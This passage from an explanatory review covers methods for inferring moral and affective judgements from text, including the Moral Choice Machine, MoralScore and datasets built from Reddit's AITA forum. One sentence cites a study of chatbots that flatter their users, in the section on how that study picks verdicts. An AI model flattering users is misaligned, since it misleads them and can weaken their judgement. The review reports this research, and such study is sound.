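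Their new method linked events by meaning instead of by where they occurred. It also kept one prepositional phrase per event, since going to the beach and going to prison are different things. Each event had a probability for each of the three labels, and three sorts of link constrained those probabilities. An event should agree with the five events whose embeddings were most similar to its own. An event with a negation in it, such as "not win", should have the opposite polarity to similar events without one. And an event should roughly agree with its parts, so that a positive value for "birthday party" helps with attending one, having one and planning one. To measure the disagreement between two sets of probabilities *v* and *u*, Ding and Riloff used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

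D(*v* ‖ *u*) = Σ *v*(*l*) log(*v*(*l*)/*u*(*l*)),

where *l* runs over the three labels. It is zero when *v* and *u* are identical. The algorithm looked for the probabilities that made the weighted total of these disagreements as small as possible, with a penalty for straying from the starting values.

This raised the average F1 to 0.714, compared with 0.663 for the starting values alone. The method labelled 175,141 events as positive or negative, of which 69,107 remained under a stricter cut-off. More than 93 per cent of the test events above that cut-off had the right label, but the method then found only about a third of the positive and negative events in the test. It wrongly changed "we steal glance" from neutral to negative, presumably because "steal" usually appears with negative words.

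### Learning from "because" and "but"

The Hokkaido group had used Japanese forms for "because" and "if" to find the consequences of one act at a time. *Minimally Supervised Learning of Affective Events Using Discourse Relations* (Saito, Murawaki and Kurohashi, 2019) used similar forms to train a model that can score any event, including one that nobody has written about. Discourse relations are links between statements, such as those marked by "so" and "but". In "I won the game, so I am glad", winning is probably good because it led to something good. In "I'm going on a picnic, but I'm worried about the weather", the picnic is probably good because "but" suggests a contrast with the worry.

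Saito and colleagues chose only 30 seed words by hand, 15 positive and 15 negative. A parser, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences, searched about 100 million sentences from the Japanese web for pairs of events joined by a causal expression such as "because" or a contrasting one such as "in spite of". In 1.4 million pairs, the later event contained a seed word and was scored accordingly. The earlier event got the same score if the link was causal and the opposite score if it was contrasting. Another 41 million causal pairs and 6 million contrasting pairs contained no seed word. The scores of these events were unknown, but the two in each pair should still match if the link was causal and differ if it was contrasting. The researchers trained their model on one million of the scored pairs and five million of each unscored type.

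Their model *p* is a neural network that gives each event *x* a score between −1 and 1. For the scored pairs, training reduces the squared difference between the model's score and the one the program had assigned. For the others it reduces

(*p*(*x*₁) − *p*(*x*₂))² for a causal pair, and

(*p*(*x*₁) + *p*(*x*₂))² for a contrasting pair.

A model could satisfy both by giving every event a score of 0. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty proportional to 1 − *p*(*x*)², which shrinks as a score approaches −1 or 1. The penalty also pushes neutral events towards −1 or 1.

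The best version correctly classified 86.6 per cent of 100,000 test events, half positive and half negative. Looking up the seed words and guessing the rest gave 50.3 per cent, so nearly all of the result came from the links. A model trained on 600,000 labelled events reached 93.3 per cent. The links helped more when labels were scarce, raising one network from 83.0 to 87.9 per cent with 6,000 labelled events. These figures are not comparable with Ding and Riloff's F1 scores, because the Japanese test had no neutral events. The test also came from a collection built for finding opinions on websites, with entries such as "There is no parking lot".

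Individual scores show what the model learned from the pairs. Getting lost scored −0.77 and not getting lost 0.84. Laughing scored 0.62 and being laughed at −0.69, a distinction that the Hokkaido word counts made poorly. The most common failure was a causal pair in which a problem leads to its solution, so that the cause is bad and the effect is good, as in "there is a bad point, so I try to improve it". After tuning, causal pairs had about a third of the weight of contrasting ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the causal pairs were noisier. Using this method for ethics would raise the same problem in every rescue story, where someone helps because someone else is in danger.

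A more basic difficulty is that affective events are good or bad *for the person who experiences them*. Breaking an ankle is a negative event even though nobody did anything wrong, and keeping the cash from a lost wallet might well count as a positive one. In 2018 Ding and Riloff even discarded events that mention only people outside the blogger's family, because they wanted the blogger's point of view. That makes sense for understanding stories, but for judging acts it leaves out many of the people an act might harm.

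### The Moral Choice Machine

A group centred on the Technical University of Darmstadt asked about approval more directly. Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into an embedding. It had learned from Wikipedia, news, forums and question-and-answer sites. They put an action into a question such as "Should I murder people?" and compared the question's embedding with the embeddings of two answers, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". The score is

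bias(*q*, *a*, *b*) = cos(*a*, *q*) − cos(*b*, *q*),

where *q* is the question, *a* the approving answer and *b* the disapproving one. The cosine measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for exactly the same direction and 0 for no relation. A positive score means that the question is closer to "yes". Because "Is it polite to…?" and "Is it allowed to…?" can have different answers, the researchers combined the scores from ten such questions.

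To test the machine on plainly good and bad actions, the researchers used a separate set of word embeddings, trained on Google News, to pick the 50 verbs closest to a list of pleasant words and the 50 closest to a list of unpleasant ones. The machine's scores for these verbs had a correlation of 0.73 with the verbs' closeness to the two lists. "Smile", "sightsee" and "cheer" scored highest, and "harm", "damage" and "slander" were among the lowest.

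That result is weaker than it looks. It compares one embedding with another, and no person rated the actions. Choosing the most extreme verbs from each end also tends to raise a correlation. Psychologists had compiled the word lists for experiments on unconscious attitudes, and the lists sort words by pleasantness, with "rainbow" and "vacation" on the pleasant list and "cancer" and "poverty" on the unpleasant one. This would explain why picnicking and brunching rank among the best actions and why rotting ranks close to slander.

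The machine's main advance was that it could handle longer phrases, not only single words. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) published scores for many of these phrases in *The Moral Choice Machine*, a longer paper with the same main title.

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Greet my friend | 0.036 |
| Kill time | 0.009 |
| Torture prisoners | 0.003 |
| Be vegetarian | −0.046 |
| Kill people | −0.047 |
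| Eat meat | −0.049 |
| Pursue the truth | −0.049 |
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Eat animal products | −0.061 |

The machine scores killing time differently from killing people, which a count of the word "kill" could not do. But it also rates eating animal products as worse than killing people, rates both meat and vegetarianism as bad, and rates torturing prisoners as hardly wrong. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that it is suitable for comparing the same action in different contexts, but that its rankings of very different actions are questionable. They also found that adding flattering adjectives could distort its scores. "Harm people" scores −0.058, "harm good people" scores −0.035, and harming "good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scores 0.019.

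In the same paper, the researchers retrained the encoder on older books, on news from three periods, and on a mixture of religious texts and national constitutions, hoping to track moral opinion across time and culture. Some results look plausible. Going to church ranks 11th among the tested actions in the religious and constitutional texts and 110th in books from 1510 to 1699, although the second rank is questionable. Other results are hard to believe. In those early books, torturing a friend is the third most positive action. In the religious and constitutional texts, marrying a rich woman ranks first and travelling to Germany second, although no passage there mentions travelling to Germany. Being moral is among the five lowest, close to being an evil person. Retraining started from the existing encoder, so a phrase missing from the new text probably keeps much of what the encoder learned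 about it from the old text. The encoder also seems to have given more weight to the shared topic of "be moral" and "be an evil person" than to their opposite meanings.

### One moral direction

The Darmstadt group soon found a way to do without the answers. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) switched to an encoder built on BERT, a newer language model, and the correlation with the word-list scores rose from 0.73 to 0.88. They then took the embeddings of selected good and bad verbs, phrased as questions, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points differs most. The score of an action with embedding *e* is its projection *e* · *m*, where *m* is a vector of length 1 in that direction. This measures how far along the direction the action lies. One direction accounted for most of the variation with the newer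 encoder, while no direction clearly dominated with the old one.

The researchers called *m* the moral direction. But they had chosen the verbs because they expected them to be things people should or shouldn't do, so the biggest difference among them was likely to be whether people should do them. The analysis can't show whether the direction stands for morality or for a broader sense of good and bad.

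Later work on current language models suggests that a single moral direction is too simple. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the categories of moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into a few basic kinds such as care and fairness, and found a clearly separable direction for each. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also found distinct directions, but they shared a common part, with an average cosine between them of about 0.22 to 0.26.

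The Darmstadt group's direction may also not be specifically moral. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally. Others differed in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence, or described something good or bad without judging anyone's conduct. In all 14 models they tested, adding one direction to the model's internal state shifted every kind of judgement alike. The models could usually identify the standard at stake when prompted, but they seem to reach the verdict mostly through a general mechanism for evaluation. Liga and colleagues tested different models from the Darmstadt group's and found their direction by a different method, but a general scale from good to bad would explain why the Moral Choice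 Machine scores brunch highly.

### Stories written to order

An action often makes sense only with its circumstances and results. *Moral Stories*, a dataset by Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), supplies all three in 12,000 short stories. Each story has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, what the main character wants, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He can walk her on the leash for an hour, after which she flops on the floor. If he lets her run free instead, she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

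Paid crowdworkers wrote these stories for the researchers. The workers received three norms from an existing collection, chose one and wrote a story around it, following instructions about what each sentence should do. So *Moral Stories* contains no harvested judgements. It is a useful comparison here because it shows what consequences look like when people invent them for a moral purpose.

On the invented stories, a classifier that saw only the action could tell moral from immoral in 79 to 84 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers divided the data. It reached 99 per cent when it also saw the norm, the situation, the intention and the consequence, and 98 to 99 per cent with only the action and consequence. Emelin and colleagues explain that the writers tended to give good actions happy results and bad actions unhappy ones, so the classifier needed only to check whether the ending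 was pleasant. They suggest that life is mostly like this too. The Hokkaido blogs give some reason to doubt that, since joy was the most common emotion around "deceiving a friend" there. A method that does well on invented stories could therefore do much worse on reported ones.

### Measuring how good or how bad

Most of the methods so far aim to tell good from bad, but hardly anyone would call speeding as wrong as killing a child. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *From Polarity to Intensity*, built MoralScore to measure how good or bad an action is. It learns from the actions and consequences in *Moral Stories* and needs only the labels "moral" and "immoral", with no ratings of severity.

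For a word such as "considerate", the system averages the embeddings of its synonyms and subtracts the average for its antonyms, which gives an axis running from inconsiderate to considerate. A text's position on the axis is the average cosine similarity between its words and the axis. The system builds such axes from a whole dictionary of synonyms and antonyms and keeps the nine that best separate the moral texts from the immoral ones. For actions, they include "thoughtful", "needless" and "bloodthirsty". For consequences, they include "righteous" and "fair", but also "fortunate", "agreeable" and "beneficial", which have more to do with luck than with morals. People decided which end of each axis was good. The system then adds up the text's positions, with a minus sign for bad traits, and takes the exponential to get a first score.

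This first score can't distinguish "killing time" from "killing a person", so the system also compares whole sentences. It sorts the training texts into seven groups by their first score and gives each group a weight *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of moral texts in the group. It draws ten texts from each group, giving priority to those similar in meaning to the text it is scoring. For each one, it estimates *o*, how much more moral that text is than the training text. The updated score is the average of *r* × *o* over all 70 comparisons.

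There are two ways to compute *o*. The probability variant uses a ranking model trained on *Scruples* to estimate the probability that the new text is the more ethical of the two, then converts that probability to odds. The distance variant takes the exponential of the distance between the two texts along the Darmstadt group's moral direction.

An example adapted from the paper shows the effect of the weights. Suppose the ranking model gives speeding a 70 per cent chance of being more ethical than killing a child, and a 30 per cent chance of being more ethical than giving a million dollars to charity. The odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If the killing is in a group with weight 0.1 and the donation in a group with weight 2.5, multiplying the odds by the weights gives 0.23 and 1.07, and the score is their average, 0.65. Being more ethical than killing a child adds little to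 speeding's score, which depends mostly on how speeding compares with good deeds.

Finally, the system scores the action and the consequence separately and adds them together:

*s* = α *s*(action) + β *s*(consequence)

Zhao and colleagues set the weights α and β by training a logistic regression to tell moral stories from immoral ones. This assumes that whatever helps separate right from wrong also measures how wrong something is.

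To see whether the scores match human opinion, Zhao and colleagues had five people rank 100 texts by how moral they were. They kept the three rankings that agreed best and measured how many places apart, on average, a text was in the system's ranking and in those three. A lower average means closer agreement.

| Ranking | All texts | Moral texts | Immoral texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with one another | 12.12 | 10.56 | 8.50 |
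| MoralScore, distance variant | 17.41 | 16.35 | 14.41 |
| MoralScore, probability variant | 18.47 | 18.19 | 12.94 |
| Moral lexicon | 30.76 | 15.92 | 13.96 |
| Model trained on ratings of social behaviour | 30.93 | 16.86 | 13.98 |
| Moral Choice Machine | 38.01 | 17.96 | 16.44 |

MoralScore does far better than the alternatives over all 100 texts, but it had an advantage because, unlike them, it had learned from the same dataset's moral and immoral labels. The human figure is also inflated, because it excludes the two rankings that agreed least.

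Putting 100 texts in random order gives an expected distance of about 33.3, and the Moral Choice Machine did worse than that. However, Zhao and colleagues used one question, "Is it ok if…?", where the original uses ten, and fed it whole sentences.

The last two columns give little evidence that MoralScore measures how right or wrong an action is, and that evidence is limited to wrong actions. If about half of the texts were moral, as expected in a random sample from this dataset, shuffling either half would give an expected distance of about 16.7. Neither variant orders the moral texts much better than that, though the probability variant does order the immoral ones better than chance. A system that put every moral text above every immoral one and shuffled the texts within each half would score about 16.7 overall, provided that the human rankings also kept the two halves apart. MoralScore's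 17.41 could therefore come almost entirely from telling right from wrong, for which it had labels.

Removing the comparisons between sentences hurts accuracy most, raising the probability variant's distance from 18.47 to 21.82. Removing the word-level axes raises it only to 19.15, and dropping the weights for action and consequence makes hardly any difference. Many of the worst mistakes involve harmless parts that add up to something objectionable, or the reverse. For example, surprising a brother with a visit is fine, and so is staying for a month, but a surprise visit that lasts a month is an imposition. Similarly, giving a student a scholarship sounds generous, but it is objectionable if his grades weren't good enough.

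### What the source text still decides

The clearest advantage of embeddings and trained networks over word counting is that they score any phrase, and can draw on what people have written about similar ones. They also handle negation, figures of speech, and who did what to whom better, at least some of the time.

Mistakes made by these methods are harder to trace. The designers of the Hokkaido program could find the sentence that led it to rate preventing a war as wrong. But when the Moral Choice Machine put eating animal products at the bottom of its list, Schramowski and colleagues could not look for the cause, because the encoder's original training text was not public. These methods also score phrases for which the source text contains nothing relevant, with no warning that the score is close to a guess.

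These methods still use hand-made lists, but at the start of the process, where the lists are shorter or less visible. Saito and colleagues began with 30 seed words. Ding and Riloff's sentiment classifier used six existing lexicons, and their 2018 method took its starting values partly from one of them. The Darmstadt group relied on psychologists' lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, and MoralScore relied on a dictionary and on people's decisions about which traits are good. A mistake in such a list now matters more, because the method spreads it to phrases that are not on the list.

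The rest comes from the habits of the people who wrote the text, including their prejudices. Jentzsch and colleagues showed this with their own formula by replacing the moral questions with ones such as "Was the plumber here today?" and the answers with "Yes, he was" and "Yes, she was". Nurses and receptionists were scored as female, and presidents and philosophers as male. The same calculation scores murder as objectionable, and both results depend on which words people tend to use together. Jentzsch and colleagues suggest editing an embedding to remove the stereotypes while keeping the prohibition on killing. Someone would have to decide which associations to remove and which to keep, and the embedding provides no basis for that decision.

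## Collecting verdicts and votes from online forums

On AITA, readers say who they think behaved badly, so researchers don't have to infer it from emotion words or distances between embeddings. Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started the forum in 2013 after disagreeing with female colleagues about the office temperature. He says in WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA* that he wanted a judgement from someone outside his social circle. One stranger replied and more or less took his side. By August 2026 the forum had 24.5 million members.

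### How the forum reaches a verdict

The title of a post begins with "AITA" ("am I the asshole") or, if the author has not acted yet, "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole"). The author describes the situation, and readers reply with one of five codes, usually with a reason. YTA means the author is at fault, NTA means the author is not, ESH ("everyone sucks here") means everybody involved is, and NAH ("no assholes here") means nobody is. Readers use INFO to ask for more detail. Only top-level comments (direct replies to the post) count towards the forum's final verdict.

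These rules make verdicts unusually easy to extract. Commenters must use a code for their vote to count, and strings such as "NTA" rarely appear for any other reason. A program can find most verdicts with regular expressions, search patterns that also match small variations in spelling. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* draws on an earlier collection of more than 7 million verdicts extracted from 15 million top-level comments.

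The forum assigns each post one verdict. According to Diggit Magazine's *r/AmItheAsshole*, a bot labels the thread with the most popular judgement after 18 hours. WHYY describes a simpler rule, in which the comment with the most votes decides the verdict. *amitheasshole flairs* gives a bot's figures for November 2022 to early April 2023. About 72 per cent of final verdicts were NTA ("not the asshole"), and 16 per cent blamed the author alone. The top comment was often an early one, appearing on average 14.5 minutes after the post.

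Some researchers keep only one verdict per story. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of chatbots that flatter their users, treats the top comment's verdict as correct and collects 2,000 posts where that verdict is YTA. Using one verdict is simple, but it hides how divided the readers were.

Counting every code avoids that problem but doesn't measure how sure people were. In one thread, a poster asked whether she was wrong to call a friend fat after the friend had called her a twig. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* counts ESH with YTA and NAH with NTA, which gives 54 per cent against the poster and 46 per cent in her favour. But only 39 per cent of the comments against her sounded certain, compared with 90 per cent of those in her favour.

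### From threads to data

Lourie and colleagues built *Scruples* from Reddit posts made between November 2018 and April 2019, which they took from the public archive Pushshift. In the samples they checked by hand, 56.2 per cent of posts and 20.5 per cent of comments were unsuitable, for example because they were deleted, too short or from a moderator. They automatically removed these using fixed rules, which reached an F1 of 0.99 for posts and 0.97 for comments.

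The program then used the tag at the front of each post's title to determine whether the event had happened (AITA) or was only a possibility (WIBTA). The researchers discarded posts tagged META, which discuss the forum itself. Further rules turned the rest of the title into an act phrase, such as "not offering to pick up my friend". These rules worked for 94.4 per cent of stories.

Authors can edit the body of a post after reading the comments. An author might add that everyone has convinced them they were wrong, and a model trained on the edited version could learn to predict the verdict from such admissions instead of from the story. On AITA, a bot saves the original text in a comment. Lourie and colleagues used that copy and dropped any post for which they could not find one.

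They also followed the forum in counting only top-level comments. A reply further down may be about another commenter's behaviour, and its writer has probably read at least one verdict already. Top-level comments are more independent, though people can still read existing ones before adding their own. A comment can also contain several codes. One comment on the twig story begins "NTA and anyone voting YTA or ESH", which mentions three codes but gives one verdict. The program used another set of rules to choose among the codes.

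The table gives the accuracy of this extraction on the hand-checked comments, and each label's share of the judgements in the development set, stories the researchers kept out of training.

| Code | Label in *Scruples* | Precision | Recall | Share of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | The other party is wrong | 0.99 | 0.94 | 54.4% |
| YTA | The author is wrong | 0.91 | 0.91 | 29.8% |
| NAH | Nobody is wrong | 1.00 | 0.86 | 8.9% |
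| ESH | Everybody is wrong | 1.00 | 0.91 | 4.8% |
| INFO | More information needed | 0.93 | 0.78 | 2.1% |

The program misses a larger share of NAH and INFO comments than of the others, so their true shares are probably a little higher. Readers blame the author alone in nearly 30 per cent of individual judgements, but only 16 per cent of the forum's final verdicts a few years later went against the author alone. Habits on the forum may have changed in between, and choosing one winning verdict per thread would also enlarge the majority's share even if opinions stayed the same.

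A more awkward problem is that *Scruples* records NTA as blame for the other party, which readers may not intend. In one story, the author opened the door to a salesperson, said "Sorry, not interested" and closed it again. All seven judgements favoured the author, so the dataset lists the salesperson, who had only knocked, as the one in the wrong. Some of the seven readers probably meant only that the author had done nothing wrong, for which the forum's own code is NAH. If many people use NTA this loosely, *Scruples* overstates how often readers blame someone.

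*Scruples* has more than 600,000 judgements on nearly 33,000 stories, an average of about 19 per story. The median is only eight, because a small number of stories attracted thousands. The earlier AITA collection is also uneven, with at least 50 verdicts on fewer than 10,000 of its 102,998 posts.

### Predicting how readers divide

Eight verdicts are a small sample. If a community is evenly split on whether to blame the person who wrote the story, eight randomly chosen readers will still divide 6–2 or more unevenly 29 per cent of the time. A majority label treats that chance result as a fact about the story. Lourie and colleagues instead trained models to predict the whole distribution of verdicts, and sought a method that would account for the number of verdicts behind each distribution.

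A language model that sorts text into categories normally ends in a softmax. This formula turns the model's raw scores *z*ⱼ, one for each label, into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ)

A result of 0.5 for "the author is wrong" can mean either that the model has good evidence that half the readers will blame the author, or that it has too little evidence to predict whether all of them will or none will.

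To separate the two, Lourie and colleagues let the model predict a range of possible splits. Start with a story for which the true shares of the five verdicts in the community are known, and call them *p*₁ to *p*₅. If *N* readers give their verdicts independently, the probability that *Y*₁ of them choose the first label, *Y*₂ the second and so on is the multinomial formula

P(*Y* | *p*) = (*N*! / ∏ *Y*ⱼ!) × ∏ *p*ⱼ^*Y*ⱼ.

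The model does not know the true shares, so it has to spread its bets over them. It does this with a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each possible set of shares a density proportional to

∏ *p*ⱼ^(αⱼ − 1).

The model computes five positive numbers, αⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ), instead of applying the softmax. Their proportions determine the expected split. Their sum, *A*, determines the model's confidence, because a large sum concentrates the distribution around that split.

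Averaging the multinomial formula over every possible set of shares, weighted by the Dirichlet distribution, gives the probability of the observed verdicts:

P(*Y* | α) = (*N*! / ∏ *Y*ⱼ!) × Γ(*A*)/Γ(*N* + *A*) × ∏ Γ(*Y*ⱼ + αⱼ)/Γ(αⱼ)

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to non-whole numbers, with Γ(*n*) = (*n* − 1)! for whole numbers. Training minimizes the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, which is −log P(*Y* | α) summed over all stories. The paper's formula has Γ(*N*) and Γ(*Y*ⱼ) in place of the factorials, which looks like a slip but doesn't affect training, since those terms don't depend on the model's output.

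The difference shows in a case with two labels and ten readers. A model that outputs α = (1, 1) predicts an even split with no confidence, so the formula gives every result from 10–0 to 0–10 the same probability, 9.1 per cent. A model that outputs (50, 50) predicts an even split with high confidence. It gives a 5–5 result a probability of 23.5 per cent and a 10–0 result only 0.15 per cent. If the readers split 5–5, the high-confidence model has the lower loss, 1.45 against 2.40. If all ten agree, its loss is 6.52, while the other model's is still 2.40. Training therefore favours high confidence only where the model can predict how people will divide.

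The method needs several verdicts per story. With only one, the formula reduces to αⱼ/*A*, which is the softmax and no longer depends on the model's confidence. Forums where many people answer the same post already provide several verdicts per story.

The Dirichlet-multinomial loss improved predictions only slightly, and the gain may have come mostly from training on all the verdicts instead of just the majority label. Lourie and colleagues tested several losses on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They measured cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the recorded verdicts, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each one, so lower is better. Training on majority labels gave 1.043 on the development set, and the Dirichlet-multinomial loss gave 1.027. But an ordinary softmax trained on the observed shares of each verdict also gave 1.027, with a better F1. Both measures use only the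 expected split of verdicts, so they don't test whether the model's separate estimate of its own confidence is accurate.

### How well anyone could do

No model can predict these verdicts perfectly. Suppose 60 per cent of a community would blame the author, and eight members comment. A majority of the eight will clear the author 17 per cent of the time, and the vote will be tied another 23 per cent. Even a model with exact data on the community's opinion would get the label wrong in some of these cases.

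Lourie and colleagues call such a predictor an oracle and estimate its score as a ceiling for other predictors. They first fit one Dirichlet distribution to all the stories to learn how divided opinion usually is. They then add each story's verdict counts to the parameters of that distribution, which gives a range of plausible true shares for each verdict. The ceiling is the oracle's expected score, averaged over that range. In simulations with data resembling the stories, the estimate for F1 was off by 0.6 per cent, rising to 3.1 per cent with only three verdicts per story.

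This calculation assumes that readers judge independently. If they copy earlier comments, the true ceiling for a model that sees only the story is lower, because the story doesn't indicate which comment came first.

*Scruples* also includes a much simpler test of about 10,000 pairs of act phrases from the titles. For each pair, five crowdworkers chose the less ethical act. When asked to compare telling a mother and grandmother to quieten a toddler in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs, all five thought the library remark was worse. The acts come from the forum, but the researchers paid for these judgements rather than harvesting them.

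The next table compares the two tests using macro F1, the plain average of each label's F1 score, so a rare label such as INFO counts as much as a common one.

| Method | Full stories (five labels) | Pairs of acts (two labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses that follow the label frequencies | 0.191 | 0.505 |
| Logistic regression on words and short phrases | 0.192 | 0.643 |
| RoBERTa with the Dirichlet-multinomial loss | 0.302 | 0.783 |
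| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.707 | 0.846 |

These results date from 2021, and RoBERTa is a weak model by today's standards. It closed about four fifths of the gap between guessing and the ceiling on pairs of acts, but only about a fifth of the gap on full stories. These fractions are a fairer comparison than the raw scores because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among five. People also did poorly on full stories, which makes some sense because one person's opinion is a poor guide to how a divided group will vote.

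The pairs are easier to predict than full stories, partly because single words can indicate which act people judged worse. Among the training pairs, crowdworkers rated acts described with "ruining" as the worse of the two 92 times and the better 18 times. "Lying" was worse 132 times and better 48 times. "Ordering" was better 31 times and worse 3 times, presumably because it often concerns food. But the most common verb, "wanting", gives hardly any help, since it was the better act in 57 per cent of its 6,608 appearances. In a full story, the same person may lie, apologise and pay for the damage, and the verdict depends on how these acts fit together. Counting words predicted those verdicts no better than guessing.

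### Situations from forums, judgements from paid workers

The stories on AITA are useful even without the votes. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 104,000 situations, each a sentence or headline long. About 30,000 are AITA titles from *Scruples*, and 32,000 are titles from r/confessions, a forum where people admit to things. The rest are sentences from a collection of short everyday stories and headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. The researchers deliberately left out the AITA verdicts and paid 137 crowdworkers to write judgements instead.

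The workers wrote between one and five rules of thumb for each situation, as if explaining the basics of good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgement of it, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", and had to make sense without the situation that inspired it. Rules also had to avoid being too vague, like one against being cheap, or too specific, like one about not tipping a cashier last Tuesday. The workers wrote 292,000 rules in all.

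One situation can produce conflicting rules. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules are that injuring people is unacceptable, that people should not steal, that betraying a friend is bad, and that wanting revenge is OK. A forum verdict would reduce these to a single code, but the rules state each reason separately. Some apply to the narrator and others to the friend.

Workers then labelled the rules and the actions in them further, including how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal, and how much pressure people feel to do or avoid it. They also estimated how many people would agree with each rule, on a scale from almost no one to more than 90 per cent. If they disagreed with a rule, they were supposed to leave its judgement unchanged and give a low estimate. A worker's estimate that half the population would agree is only that worker's impression, whereas thirty AITA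 readers provide a sample of actual opinions, however skewed.

The workers also knew less about the cases than the forum's users did. They saw titles such as "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend", but not the paragraphs explaining whether she had a cold or cancer. Titles work well for collecting general rules, but rules based on titles alone are a poor substitute for verdicts on what happened.

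Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, applied the same format to chatbots. They took questions from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, and selected those with moral content by searching for moral and strongly subjective words. Three chatbots answered the questions, and three crowdworkers per answer each wrote a rule that the answer followed or broke. When a chatbot answered that it smoked marijuana for its anxiety, the rules included "Breaking the law is wrong" and one in favour of any medical treatment that works. The corpus has 99,000 rules for 38,000 pairs of questions and answers. Delphi and other judge models later learned from *Social Chemistry 101*, so paid workers' rules have influenced machine ethics at least as much as forum users' own verdicts.

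Newer Reddit datasets differ in which posts and verdicts they include. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* keeps every verdict on its AITA posts from 2024, along with the reason given for each. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* discards posts of fewer than 1,000 characters and ends up with 2,939 dilemmas. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* has only 135 dilemmas, but a median of 215 verdicts on each. It includes 105 of them because the minority side had at least 30 per cent of the votes, so the set is a poor guide to how often people disagree on the forum as a whole.

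*Moral Compass* (Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in separating forum stories from forum users' judgements. The researchers gathered 13,576 cases from 28 Reddit forums and had language models fill in the consequences, the intentions and the final label of right, wrong or grey. A model trained on this dataset would therefore learn language models' judgements of Reddit stories. Eight ethicists checked 32 of the cases. The researchers also compared the labels with the top comments on 1,000 cases and report that they largely agreed, but they give no figure and barely describe the comparison, so it is unclear how closely the labels match the judgements of Reddit's readers.

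### Votes as comparisons

Most forums have no codes like AITA's, but nearly all of Reddit has upvotes and downvotes. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Scores are hard to compare across threads, because comments in busy threads get higher scores. Even within a thread, early comments have had longer to collect votes.

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues accounted for how long comments had been visible when they built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023), which contains about 385,000 comparisons between comments from 18 forums. They compared only comments on the same post, and only where the later comment had the higher score, since that score could not be due to longer exposure. When the earlier comment scored higher, the reason might be quality or just exposure, so the researchers left those pairs out. One line of the dataset's documentation reverses this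 rule, which contradicts the explanation and the description of the data fields.

The post needed a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2. The researchers also excluded edited posts, as well as comments by moderators or by the person who had asked the question. A language model trained on all the forums chose the winning comment in 72 to 73 per cent of test pairs, and in 65 to 80 per cent on individual forums. Training only on pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score could help, even though it left fewer pairs, because a few stray votes are unlikely to reverse a gap that large.

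These comparisons record preferences but very few moral judgements. The researchers picked forums such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice, where people value answers for being helpful, and they warn against using the data to reduce harm. They also warn that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the more accurate one, and that visible scores influence later voters. A model trained on one forum does badly on an unrelated one. Learning moral preferences this way would require forums where people vote on conduct, and researchers could not assume that the result would apply elsewhere.

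### Learning from what a community accepts

Gerard and Volkova wanted to do without even these comparisons. Their method, density-guided response optimization (DGRO), dates from March 2026 and trains a language model to write replies like those a community already accepts. It begins with the replies to the 150 earlier posts most similar to a new post *h*, and turns every reply into an embedding. The score of a candidate reply with embedding *x* is, up to a constant,

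log [ (1/*k*) Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ⱼ) ],

where the sum runs over the embeddings *x*ⱼ of the replies to those *k* similar posts. The kernel *K* measures closeness. In its usual form it is exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between the two embeddings and σ sets how quickly closeness fades. With σ = 1, an accepted reply at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.88 to the sum, and one at a distance of 2 contributes 0.14. A candidate therefore scores well if many accepted replies lie close to it.

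Gerard and Volkova used this score on pairs from the Stanford dataset in their test on seven Reddit forums. Density predicted voters' choices without any labels, but the results varied a good deal by forum.

| Forum | Density near similar posts | Density over a sample of the whole forum | Model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| r/askhr | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
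| r/asksciencefiction | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| r/changemyview | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| r/askbaking | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Restricting the comparison to similar posts helps on every forum, because a normal reply to a question about dismissal differs from a normal reply to one about holiday pay, and mixing them obscures what is normal for each. On r/askhistorians the method almost matches the model trained on votes, but on r/askculinary it is only slightly better than chance, perhaps because a good cooking tip need not resemble other cooking tips.

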